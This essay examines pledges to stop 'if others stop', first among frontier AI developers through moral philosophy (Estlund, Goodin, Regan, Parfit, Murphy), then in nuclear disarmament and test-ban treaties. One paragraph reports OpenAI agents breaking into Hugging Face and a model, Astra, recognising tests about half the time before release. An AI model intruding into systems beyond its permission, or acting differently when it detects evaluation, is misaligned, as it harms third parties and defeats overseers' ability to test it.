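Mowshowitz's answer also fits into a few lines:

1. Building something that might kill everyone is wrong unless the builder has a very good reason.
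2. That someone else would build it anyway is not such a reason.
3. So a developer cannot defend building it merely by pointing to its rivals.

Mowshowitz rejected the "someone else will" defense in response to Alexander's comparison of building frontier AI with using it. He says he is not a deontologist (someone who judges acts by rules and duties as well as by their results). He accepts that a person might weigh the harms and benefits and build anyway, but wants that person to admit to doing something bad.

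Mowshowitz could be right to reject the "someone else will" defense even if Alexander is right that the world would be worse off without the careful developer. The defense treats developers as interchangeable, whereas plan C depends on their being different. Mowshowitz also replies separately on the facts. He expects that a developer stopping on its own, in a reasonable way, would make a worldwide pause more likely and might even help plan C.

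Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that plan C is more thoughtfully expressed than the openly domineering plan of racing because "we are the good guys", but amounts to the same thing in practice. He has identified a real weakness, because every developer would like to think it is the most careful. If four developers each believe this and follow plan C, all four will race, though at most one of them is right. Alexander's argument gives a reason to continue only to a developer that really is more careful than the others.

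*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander said his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments. His second was a pause agreed among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepted that they might fail to reach one. A company that tried hard to arrange a joint pause and failed would be in a different moral position from one that never tried, and philosophers have studied that difference for some time.

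### The surgeons who both stay away

In *Utopophobia* (2020), David Estlund describes a patient who will die unless one surgeon, Slice, cuts him open and another, Patch, stitches him up. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony instead of painlessly. Both surgeons go golfing, and neither would have come to the hospital even if the other had.

Slice can say that cutting would have been cruel because Patch wasn't coming to stitch the wound, and Patch can say that there was no wound to stitch. Each surgeon seems to have acted correctly given what the other was doing, yet the patient dies because both went golfing. Estlund suggests that a moral requirement can fall on the two surgeons together without falling on either one separately. Applied to AI, this would mean that the leading developers together ought to stop, but that none of them does wrong by continuing while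 the others do. That may be correct, but it would mean that no particular developer is to blame.

Robert Goodin argues in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012) that being unwilling to do a duty does not excuse someone from it. Other people's unwillingness can excuse him from his part in a joint task, but only if he was genuinely willing to do that part if they were willing to do theirs. If everyone is unwilling, nobody has an excuse and all of them are to blame.

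If Slice had cleared his morning and would have operated as soon as Patch appeared, he has an excuse and Patch does not. If each would have gone golfing whatever the other did, neither has an excuse. On this view, the surgeons' fault is that they were not prepared to operate together, even though each was right not to operate alone. To judge Slice, we need to know what he would have done if Patch had been willing.

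Goodin's test requires only that the others be willing to act, even if they haven't yet done so. When two developers each sincerely pledge to stop if the other does, both are willing, so neither can cite the other's unwillingness as an excuse. They can only plead ignorance, like the two developers in the background section who each put the other's chance of pausing at 60%. Ignorance is a poor excuse when finding out would have been easy. Slice, for example, can't reasonably say he didn't know Patch was free if he never telephoned him.

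The US and Chinese governments do poorly under Goodin's test, since neither has offered to slow down if the other did. If they ought to slow down together, their shared reluctance excuses neither of them. Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax would be a better defense if it were true, because the two governments would then have no joint duty to slow down.

### Being willing, and saying so

An executive who says he would stop if others did gives some evidence of willingness, but his company must also remain able to stop. A developer that signs contracts or takes on debts it could not honor during a halt has made itself unable to keep its pledge. A developer that means its pledge would decide beforehand which training runs to stop, where to move the staff, and how to pay for the delay.

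A developer that was willing to stop would also say what evidence it would accept that its rivals had stopped. If it can always find fault with that evidence, it is not willing in practice, whatever its executives sincerely believe. It must also be ready to stop once its rivals have paused, when continuing is most tempting because racing has become more profitable.

Even a valid excuse covers only actions that depend on what others do. Patch's absence excuses Slice from cutting, but not from giving the patient a painkiller. Similarly, a rival's refusal to join a year-long halt cannot excuse a developer from a six-week delay it can manage alone, or from protecting its models against theft. Anthropic's argument against stopping alone therefore applies only to long pauses, as its own delay in November showed.

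If Amodei meant to include a temporary joint pause when he called pausing "undesirable", Anthropic would fail Goodin's test even if all its rivals refused to stop.

### Cooperating with whoever is willing

Both surgeons are needed, so if one refuses, the other can do nothing useful. AI developers seldom face such a stark choice, since several could slow down while another continues. Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) is about what people should do when only some of the others are willing to cooperate. He begins with two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button to push. The numbers below show the total good that results, which both want to maximize.

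| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

If Poof is not going to push, Whiff does best by not pushing either, because 6 is better than 0. The same is true of Poof if Whiff is not going to push. So both can hold back and get 6 when they could have had 10, even though each did the best he could given the other's choice. Neither has broken a rule that each person should do whatever has the best results, taking the others' behavior as fixed.

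Regan proposes that people first find out who else is willing to cooperate. Those who are willing should then act together to get the best result they can, given what the others will do. Whiff and Poof both push if they both follow this principle, but if Poof is unwilling, Whiff rightly holds back.

Suppose three of four leading developers are willing to slow down and the fourth is not. On Regan's principle, the three still have to ask what they should do together, given that the fourth will carry on, and can't treat its refusal as permission to act separately. The answer might be a joint delay short enough to keep them ahead of the fourth, a common standard for testing models, or, if the fourth is reckless and close behind, continuing to build. Alexander's second choice, a pause among the most careful companies, fits this principle well. Hassabis's remark at Davos that a partial pause would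 be "no use unless the whole world agrees" doesn't fit it unless he had already considered what a smaller group could achieve.

In practice, it is hard to find out who is willing to cooperate. If Whiff thinks Poof will push with probability p, pushing has an expected value of 10p and holding back has an expected value of 6(1 − p), so he should push when p is above 37.5%. The threshold for the developers in the background section was two-thirds. The thresholds differ partly because a developer that races past a paused rival still gains something, whereas Whiff and Poof share a single result. Regan's principle suits people who want the same thing, but competing companies' goals only partly overlap.

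### The scientist who takes the weapons job

The defense that someone else would do the work is older than AI. Jonathan Glover examined it in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), where one of his examples is a scientist who uses it to defend working on weapons. Glover judged acts largely by their consequences, so he had to take the defense seriously. He asked whether the act really made no difference, and found that people often say so because their own share of the harm is small.

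In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, worried that this is wrong, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share, even though he did not noticeably harm anyone. By the same reasoning, a developer that contributes a little to a very large risk cannot excuse itself by calling the contribution small.

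But if another scientist really would do exactly the same work, Glover's answer depends on side effects, such as whether a refusal influences other people. He was wary of refusing just to avoid personal involvement in wrongdoing, an attitude he associated with Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who wrote that the lie might come into the world, but not through him.

Bernard Williams had more sympathy for the person who refuses. In his part of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), George, a chemist with small children and poor health, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague tells him that the job would otherwise go to a man without scruples, who would push the research along faster. If only results matter, George should obviously take the job. Williams thought many people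 would wonder whether that could be the right answer, because each of us is specially responsible for what he does himself.

George's colleague argues that a reluctant chemist would be better than an eager one, which is the same kind of argument Alexander makes for plan C. But George would do less harm by working slowly, whereas a careful developer under plan C must work as fast as it can to stay ahead. George would also be filling a single vacancy that another chemist would take if he refused. When a company leaves the race, no equally capable company is waiting to replace it, although rivals may hire its researchers and buy its chips.

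The comparison with George fits individual employees more closely. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz quotes Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google because his team was developing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper. Google can presumably find another engineer, so his resignation directly affects the work only if he was unusually hard to replace, but it may also influence colleagues and the public.

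Williams did not think that refusing was always right. In his companion example, a captain is about to shoot 20 captives and offers to free 19 of them if a traveler, Jim, will shoot one. Williams thought that Jim should probably accept. So when enough lives are at stake, a careful developer's claim that it would prevent something worse is worth considering. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, while a developer is guessing what its rivals will do. The people a developer puts at risk also have not asked it to take that risk, whereas the captives would want Jim to accept.

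### Harms that many cause together, and fair shares

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because of its effects even if that act by itself makes no one worse off. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither makes him worse off than he would have been anyway, but Parfit argued that each still acts wrongly because together they kill him. On his account, the people who together harm someone are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

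This account can be applied to three developers that use the same flawed training method. Suppose there is a 20% risk of catastrophe if any of them finishes, and because they share the flaw, a second or third finishing would not add to the risk. The risk stays at 20% if one or two stop, and falls to zero only if all three do. Each developer can truthfully say that stopping alone would not reduce the risk, but each belongs to the smallest group that could have removed it.

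A defender of plan C would change the example so that one developer's model is safe and its research reduces the risk from the other two from 20% to 15%. If only those two stopped, the risk would be zero, so they alone make up the group that causes it. The careful developer is then not to blame on Parfit's account. The remaining dispute, as between Alexander and Mowshowitz, is whether such a developer exists.

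Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that a duty to help others should not become more demanding because other people neglect it. In his view, no one has to sacrifice more than would be required if everyone did their share, but other people's failure to do theirs does not cancel the duty.

Suppose a year-long halt by all the leading developers would cost each of them $6 billion, while a developer that stopped alone would lose customers and forgo $3 billion a month, or $36 billion over the year. If Murphy's limit applies to companies, the developer need not stop alone for the full year. But it still owes a sacrifice of up to $6 billion, enough for a two-month pause, if that would do some good. Fairness to itself is therefore a reason for the developer to take a shorter pause, but not a reason to refuse to pause at all.

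Many people find Murphy's limit too lenient. If two children are drowning and two adults are nearby, each adult's fair share is to rescue one child. If one adult walks away, Murphy's principle does not require the other to go back for the second child, even if doing so would take little sacrifice. The objection is at least as strong when everyone is in danger.

Murphy also meant his limit to apply to duties to help people, not to duties to avoid harming them. A burglar cannot justify continuing by saying he would stop if other burglars did. By stopping, he fulfills his duty, whatever the others do. So a conditional pause pledge makes sense as a moral defense only if stopping, like the operation, contributes to something developers have to achieve together. If building a dangerous model is more like burglary, other developers' willingness to stop doesn't affect whether a developer should.

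The risk from frontier AI depends partly on what all developers do, but each developer also endangers people with its own systems, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Rodriguez says that outside testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether its model Astra was safe, partly because it could recognize about half the time that it was being tested. OpenAI released it anyway. A rival's conduct might explain why OpenAI hurried, but that risk came from OpenAI's own model.

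Someone who thinks consequences can justify imposing such a risk might compare a careful developer to an ambulance driver who speeds through traffic. The driver endangers bystanders to prevent a more likely death. Most people accept this because ambulances usually save lives and because the public has made rules about who may drive them and how. The developer's case would be similar if the developer could show that it reduced the total danger and if someone else had agreed to the trade.

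### What happens when one developer stops

In Estlund's example, a surgeon who turns up alone does no good, and he does harm if he starts cutting. A developer that stops alone might remove the risk from its own models and might persuade others to stop, but it might also increase the danger by leaving the lead to someone more careless. Its moral position under plan C depends on how large these effects are.

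Suppose a worldwide pause would guarantee a good outcome and has a 10% chance of happening if a careful developer continues. Without a pause, the chance of a good outcome is 70% if that developer stays in the race and 60% if it leaves. If it continues, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.70), or 73%. In an exchange Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander estimates a 25% chance of doom, which implies a similar figure of 75%.

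If the developer stops and the chance of a worldwide pause becomes a, the overall chance of a good outcome is a + 0.60(1 − a). This is better than 73% only if a is above 32.5%. Stopping would have to more than triple the chance of a pause, which would be hard for one company to do.

But if the developer's presence adds only two percentage points, making the chance without it 68%, *a* has to rise only to about 16%. If its presence speeds up the race so much that everyone would be safer without it, stopping is better even if nobody follows. The conclusion depends heavily on how much good a careful developer does, which is hard to measure and which the developer has an interest in overestimating.

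Alexander thinks a careful developer could achieve a lot. He wrote that a really good version of plan C would work at least 90% of the time, though he added that this would be a much better world than he expected. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to think that one side could solve the alignment problem with a lead of six to 12 months. His doubt seems reasonable, because the companies have so far used much of their extra time to fix faults in their current models.

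Most of the evidence that stopping influences others comes from individuals. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Mowshowitz believes this was a tipping point for public attention. He cites the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. It still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues. The attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed politicians, so it is hard to tell how much of the change Coxon caused.

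A pause could also draw public attention without leading a rival to stop. The halts of 2026 provide little evidence of whether one developer's pause would influence others, because none of the companies that halted had asked the others to follow. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a pause that ends if nobody follows, which would be one way to test this.

### Working to make the condition come true

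A pledge to stop if others stop does not oblige whoever makes it to persuade the others to stop, and Goodin denies that people have a general duty to help others do their duty. In the abstract of a talk at Stockholm University, he argues for a weaker duty to let others do theirs. He says people owe this duty mainly to those whom the others' duty protects.

Even this weaker duty constrains AI developers. Each says it cannot stop because the others are racing, so each one's racing makes it harder for the others to stop. A developer that hired away a paused rival's researchers, or lobbied against a law that would halt everyone, would be obstructing the joint halt it claims to want. The public, which the halt would protect, could complain even if the rival had no right to.

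We can also expect more of a company that relies on a conditional pledge because it claims to be willing to stop, and willing people usually try to bring about what they want when they can. Slice would telephone Patch. OpenAI has done something of this sort by publishing the perplexity of its base models over time, a measure of how poorly they predict text. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI suggested the figure could help people follow progress and pace frontier development. If rivals published theirs too, each company would have a little more evidence of whether the others were slowing down.

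Anthropic's record is mixed. It let METR into its offices and delayed a training run. But Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies is a real job now* that the company circulated a draft federal law that would let the government halt training only if it proved an imminent risk in court, and each order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also bar states from halting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

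Wiblin, a critic of the draft, notes that the White House would keep its existing powers, such as export controls. A high standard of proof might also keep a government from punishing developers for political reasons. Still, a government order is one of the few things that could stop all of Anthropic's American rivals at once. If Anthropic would stop when they did, it has a reason to want such an order to be easier to obtain.

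## Nuclear disarmament promised for when security conditions allow

Like AI companies, governments with nuclear weapons cite an unmet condition as a reason for not stopping, but they have had much longer to work toward meeting it. In the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, countries with nuclear weapons promised to negotiate giving them up, and the others promised never to acquire any. Nonproliferation eLearning's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* calls this exchange the "Grand Bargain". The treaty recognizes the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom as its five nuclear-weapon states. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War weapons, but all five states say, in one form or another, that full disarmament depends on better security conditions.

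Countries without nuclear weapons must accept international inspections under an agreement that has to take effect within 18 months, while the nuclear states have no deadline for disarming.

### What Article VI requires

Article VI contains the promise to disarm. *Nuclear Disarmament*, a Stanford paper on the article's meaning, quotes it as requiring every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. Under general and complete disarmament, countries would give up nearly all their weapons and armed forces, not only the nuclear ones. The article sets no specific date for ending the arms race and doesn't mention timing at all for nuclear disarmament.

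Lawyers disagree about how much this demands, and *The Meaning of Article VI* describes the exact scope of the duty as uncertain. In a non-binding advisory opinion in 1996, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, held that states must pursue talks on nuclear disarmament in good faith and also "bring to a conclusion" those talks. The judges agreed on this unanimously, but split on the question the UN General Assembly had asked them, which was whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be legal.

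Christopher Ford, an American lawyer and diplomat, called the court's reading legally ill founded in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007). He argued that Article VI requires only that states pursue negotiations, as its wording says. Ford's reading fits the text better, since no country can promise that a negotiation with others will succeed. But under his reading the nuclear states must still negotiate in good faith, and Article VI does not suspend that duty when relations are bad.

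The link to general disarmament is also open to dispute. Article VI lists general disarmament as a separate subject for negotiation, but in the preamble the parties look forward to eliminating nuclear arsenals "pursuant to" a treaty on general and complete disarmament (Centre for International Law, *1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1968). Russia relies on this link. Belousov told the treaty's members in May 2026 that nuclear disarmament must be an "integral part" of efforts toward general disarmament (*Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2026). Taken literally, this would let Russia keep its last warheads until other countries had also given up their tanks and artillery, which nobody is negotiating.

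### From thirteen steps to "conditions"

MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* recounts that members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. They chose the indefinite extension. The non-nuclear states thereby lost their best means of pressure, which was to renew the treaty for a few years at a time, each time on condition of progress toward disarmament.

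Five years later, at the 2000 review conference, they obtained more definite commitments when all members agreed on thirteen practical steps toward disarmament. The nuclear states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals completely. Other steps called for bringing the nuclear test ban into force, keeping the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses, and finishing a treaty within five years to ban the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. Outsiders could check whether governments had done these things, and they mostly had not. The United States left the missile-defense treaty in 2002, and negotiations on the production ban have still not begun.

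The thirteen steps also set conditions on cuts, which were to promote international stability and respect "undiminished security for all". Members repeated that phrase in 2010 and strengthened it to "undiminished and increased security" (Carnegie Endowment, 2018). These conditions give governments a way out, because they can object to almost any cut by arguing that it would leave somebody less secure.

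In 2018 the United States made security conditions the main subject of a working paper, *Creating the Conditions for Nuclear Disarmament*, which it submitted to a meeting of treaty members in Geneva. Ford, by then an assistant secretary of state, delivered the US statement on disarmament there. By March 2019 the initiative had been renamed "Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament", which avoided the word "conditions". Ford described its purpose as exploring how countries might "ameliorate conditions in the global security environment" and so make progress on disarmament more likely (quoted in Burford, Meier and Ritchie, 2019). Its working group first met in Washington that July, according to Ford's *Inaugurating a New and More Realistic Global Disarmament Dialogue* (2019).

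The thirteen steps were actions for the nuclear states to take on their weapons, while the new initiative was an invitation to both nuclear and non-nuclear countries to discuss why the nuclear states were not yet ready to give them up.

### The argument for improving relations first

Ford's case begins with the preamble, in which the parties wish to ease international tension and strengthen trust "in order to facilitate" disarmament. In New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Wisdom for a New Disarmament Discourse*, he adds that the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada held the same view by November 1945, when they declared that the answer lay in "creating conditions of mutual trust". On this view, countries keep nuclear weapons because they fear one another. An agreement that removed the weapons but not the fear would collapse, or one side would rearm in the first serious crisis.

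South Africa's case supports this argument. It is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. In 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had dismantled its six bombs, and explained that the threat had receded once Cuban troops agreed to leave Angola and the Cold War ended. The approaching end of white rule probably mattered as well. Still, the government gave up its bombs after its security reason for having them weakened, without waiting for general disarmament.

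The preamble's wording is weaker support for delaying disarmament until security conditions improve. Lower tension and greater trust would make disarmament easier, but they do not necessarily have to come first, and members that have promised to act cannot wait for them. The binding promise is in Article VI, which requires members to negotiate and does not mention tension or trust.

### The critics and the prohibition treaty

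Critics object that the governments that set this condition also strongly influence whether it is met. Security conditions for the five nuclear states depend largely on how they treat each other and their neighbors. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, China has been expanding its arsenal quickly, and the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran in 2026. Each of these decisions made other governments feel less safe. If bad relations postpone the duty to disarm, a nuclear state can delay its own disarmament by making those relations worse.

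Nobody has proposed a number, an event or a judge to settle whether the security environment has become good enough, so the condition also fails the first two of the five questions in the background section. South Africa could at least point to soldiers leaving Angola. A critic of Ford's wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that his initiative was a process that "could last forever, and is probably meant to". The claim about motive is a guess, but the process could last forever whatever Ford intended.

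Many non-nuclear states stopped waiting for the nuclear states to disarm. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans its members from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use them. Its drafters required only 50 countries to ratify it, so that the nuclear states could not hold it up, and it took effect in January 2021. Unlike Article VI, the treaty requires disarmament by a deadline. A nuclear-armed country that joins must immediately take its weapons out of service and then destroy them within ten years, a limit the members set in 2022.

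None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the prohibition treaty, so it has not removed any warheads. Belousov rejected what he called attempts to impose an "immediate and unconditional renunciation" of nuclear weapons before countries had developed other ways to keep themselves secure. "Immediate" overstates the demand, since the treaty allows ten years. But his worry about security is serious, and the treaty's members have not yet shown how inspectors would confirm that a large nuclear power had destroyed all its nuclear weapons. According to the PIR Center (2026), a Russian research institute, Belousov considers the main division within the NPT to be between supporters of unconditional disarmament and the nuclear states.

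### What happened to the stockpiles

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, which they keep up to date for the Federation of American Scientists, that the number of nuclear warheads in the world fell 83%, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026. They add that most of the reduction took place in the 1990s, although officials like to credit recent arms-control agreements.

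The total includes about 2,440 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The other 9,745 are available for use, and their number is no longer falling. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the increase over the past year at about 130, though part of this may come from better information about Russia's weapons rather than new ones. The total is still declining only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. A government that cites the shrinking total as proof of continuing disarmament is therefore mostly describing decisions made years ago.

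Ford's critics and defenders can both find support in the decline in nuclear arsenals, because relations improved over the same period as the two sides cut weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles in 1987, two years before the Berlin Wall came down, but the largest cuts followed the end of the Cold War.

A model of arms races by the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson helps show what the two sides disagree about. In a version with made-up numbers, each of two countries every year adds weapons equal to 10% of its rival's arsenal, retires 20% of its own because weapons are expensive, and adds another 400 because of hostility that has other causes. Both arsenals settle at 4,000, where each country adds 400 weapons in response to its rival and 400 out of hostility, and retires 800.

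If relations improve and hostility adds only 200 weapons a year, both arsenals shrink to 2,000 without any treaty. If instead a treaty cuts both to 2,000 while hostility stays the same, each country adds 200 + 400 weapons and retires 400, so its arsenal grows to 2,200 in a year and keeps climbing toward 4,000. This is what Ford fears. But if inspections and regular meetings under the treaty also halve the hostility, both arsenals stay at 2,000. The dispute is about whether making cuts can improve relations enough for the cuts to last.

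The size of the American nuclear stockpile has not closely followed relations with Moscow. According to figures the Pentagon declassified in 2010, the United States had about 22,200 usable warheads in 1989 and 11,000 in 1994. It still had about 10,600 in 2000, although relations for most of those six years were far better than in the Cold War. The stockpile then fell by half, to about 5,100 in 2009, while relations were getting worse. Good relations probably made the first cuts possible but did not sustain them. The later cuts suggest that a government can give up weapons it considers surplus without waiting for its rival to become friendlier.

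Russian and American arsenals also have not grown much as relations collapsed. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's (SIPRI) *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) found that both countries' usable stockpiles were relatively stable in 2025, three years after the invasion of Ukraine. This is some evidence against the claim that early cuts are soon reversed. However, both countries' new missile programs have had long delays, and until recently a treaty limited how many weapons they could deploy. SIPRI expects both to deploy more in the years ahead.

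### The end of New START

That treaty was New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them. It could be extended only once, and the two countries had already done so, so it was due to end on February 5, 2026.

In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States "does the same" and avoids steps that would "undermine or disrupt the existing balance of deterrence", according to Meduza's *Putin proposes extending only remaining U.S.–Russia nuclear treaty* (2025). This was in several ways a better conditional pledge than any AI company has made, because it named one rival, gave exact numbers and had an end date. The condition about deterrence was much looser, because Putin could decide for himself that an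 American missile-defense project had upset the balance.

Checking compliance would also have been hard. Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and both countries had stopped exchanging data on their deployed weapons. CISAC's *Responding to Putin’s Proposal to Extend New START* notes that a January 2025 US government report found that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit during 2024.

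The White House press secretary called the offer "pretty good" (Arms Control Association, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*), but Washington gave no formal answer before the treaty expired. Trump then rejected the offer and called for a "new, improved and modernized Treaty" (Cyprus Mail, *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits*, 2026). American opponents of the old limits argued that the United States needed more deployed weapons to deter both Russia and China. But accepting the offer would have delayed an American build-up by a year at most, and Washington could have spent that year negotiating the new treaty Trump wanted. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) points out that the two countries now have no agreed limits on their arsenals for the first time since 1972.

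### Each nuclear state names the others

The NPT's next review conference, held in New York that spring, ended on May 22 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The immediate obstacle was Iran. Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence barring Iran from ever seeking nuclear weapons, which Iran refused to accept. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five nuclear states' resistance to serious talks about disarmament.

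Even a successful conference would have committed the five nuclear-weapon states to very little. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft while accusing one another in public. By the fourth revision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the text no longer mentioned the urgency of disarmament or a successor to New START. It had also lost the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Article VI requires negotiations, but the remaining text called only for dialogue to ease tension, which "could facilitate future arms control discussions".

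The table below lists each country's usable warheads at the start of 2026, according to Kristensen and colleagues, and the rivals its government blames. The rivals listed for France and the United Kingdom come from a joint NATO statement reported in Gray's *NATO criticises Russian and Chinese nuclear stances* (2026).

| Country | Usable warheads | Latest change | Whom it blames |
|---|---|---|---|
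| Russia | 4,400 | Roughly stable, with more deployments likely | The United States, the United Kingdom and France |
| United States | 3,700 | Roughly stable, with more deployments likely | Russia and China |
| China | 620 | Growing faster than any other arsenal | "One certain country", clearly the United States |
| France | 290 | President Macron ordered an increase in March 2026 | Russia and China |
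| United Kingdom | 225 | Raised its ceiling to 260 in 2021 | Russia and China |

In these complaints, the United States is waiting for China, China for the United States and Russia, and Russia for the West. Yeaw (2026), in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, said that any future agreement must include both Russia and China. Two days earlier, Sun (2026), in *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*, had told the conference that the countries with the largest arsenals must go first. Sun also said that Washington was using other countries' weapons as a "pretext" for its own spending, and that China had "no interest" in the talks Washington proposed. Belousov said that Russia will decide its course by watching all three Western nuclear powers.

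Of these conditions, China's comes closest to something others could meet. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I (Nuclear Disarmament)* (2026) calls for further American and Russian cuts as a way of "creating conditions" for the other nuclear states to join in. Cuts can at least be counted. China also has a fair point about size, since the United States has about six times as many usable warheads. But Beijing did not say how low the two larger arsenals would have to go. Those arsenals have shrunk by tens of thousands of warheads since the 1980s, and China has responded to the smaller gap by expanding its own arsenal.

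Yeaw told the conference in April that the crisis in international security was "not an excuse for inaction", a change of emphasis from the 2018 initiative. He brought proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. After the conference, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, replied that the conditions for a substantive dialogue were "fundamentally lacking", according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*. Russia was applying the security condition to negotiations as well as to disarmament, although negotiating is the one thing that even Ford's narrow reading of Article VI requires.

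Kimball proposes that all five states start by freezing their long-range launchers, such as missile silos and submarines, at current numbers, with verification. No one would have to decide first whether the world had become safe enough. China might have less reason to refuse this than a freeze on warheads, because it already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, by Kristensen and Korda's estimate. The freeze would not stop Russia from putting more warheads on each missile, which SIPRI expects it to do. But satellites can photograph new silos and submarines under construction, so each government would have its own evidence of whether the others were keeping to the limit.

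## The nuclear test ban: a treaty that waits for 44 named states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, takes effect 180 days after the 44 countries named in its Annex 2 have all ratified it. Anyone can check whether this condition is met, unlike the condition that the world be safe enough for nuclear disarmament. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* counts 179 ratifications in all, but only 35 of the 44 named countries have ratified, so the other nine are keeping the ban out of force.

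Yet nuclear testing has almost stopped. Countries had carried out nearly 2,050 tests by the time the treaty opened for signature, or about 40 a year since 1945. In the thirty years since, there have been ten: two each by India and Pakistan in 1998, and six by North Korea between 2006 and 2017. These figures count several devices fired together as one test. The main nuclear powers each stopped under a moratorium on their own testing, usually on condition that others did not test.

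### Why the negotiators chose 44 countries

Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a history of the negotiations, recounts that most diplomats left the entry-into-force rule until last and expected it to be settled easily. Many wanted the treaty to start after a set number of ratifications, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with 65. Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt insisted that every country able to test join first, which in practice meant the five recognized nuclear-weapon states plus India, Israel and Pakistan. Their concern was reasonable, since a ban without India would have bound Pakistan while leaving its main rival free to test.

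Britain suggested a rule covering only those eight, but India, China and Israel objected to being singled out. A later draft listed countries that would host important monitoring facilities, and India withdrew its facilities in response. The final text used a criterion that was harder to escape, naming the members of the Geneva negotiating conference that had nuclear power or research reactors. This brought in countries such as Bangladesh and Peru, which had no plans to test, and gave each of them as much power to hold up the treaty as the United States had.

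The chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, had proposed a fallback. If the strict condition was still unmet after five years, 75 ratifications would be enough unless a country that had ratified asked for a conference. The conference could then bring the treaty into force by a two-thirds vote. Russia and Britain rejected this, and Ramaker gave way as time ran out. More than 80 countries had ratified by the end of 2001, so his proposal would probably have brought the ban into force in 2002.

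Under Ramaker's rule, the treaty would not have bound the United States or China, and inspectors could not have entered either country without permission. But it would have bound Russia, Britain and France, which had all ratified by then, not to test. The adopted text instead lets the ratifying countries hold conferences on how to speed up ratification. Some delegates called these "handwringing" conferences before the first one met. *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025), written for the 2025 Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the CTBT, conceded that the prospect of entry into force "remains unclear".

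### How the holdouts point to one another

The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed the treaty but never ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

India objected in 1996 that the treaty set no timetable for the nuclear states to disarm, and that the 44-country rule pressured it to join. Pakistan voted for the treaty at the United Nations but said it would not sign unless India did. After both countries tested in 1998, their prime ministers told the General Assembly that they were prepared, under certain conditions, to stop delaying the treaty by September 1999. Neither followed through, and in October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, which removed much of the pressure on India and Pakistan.

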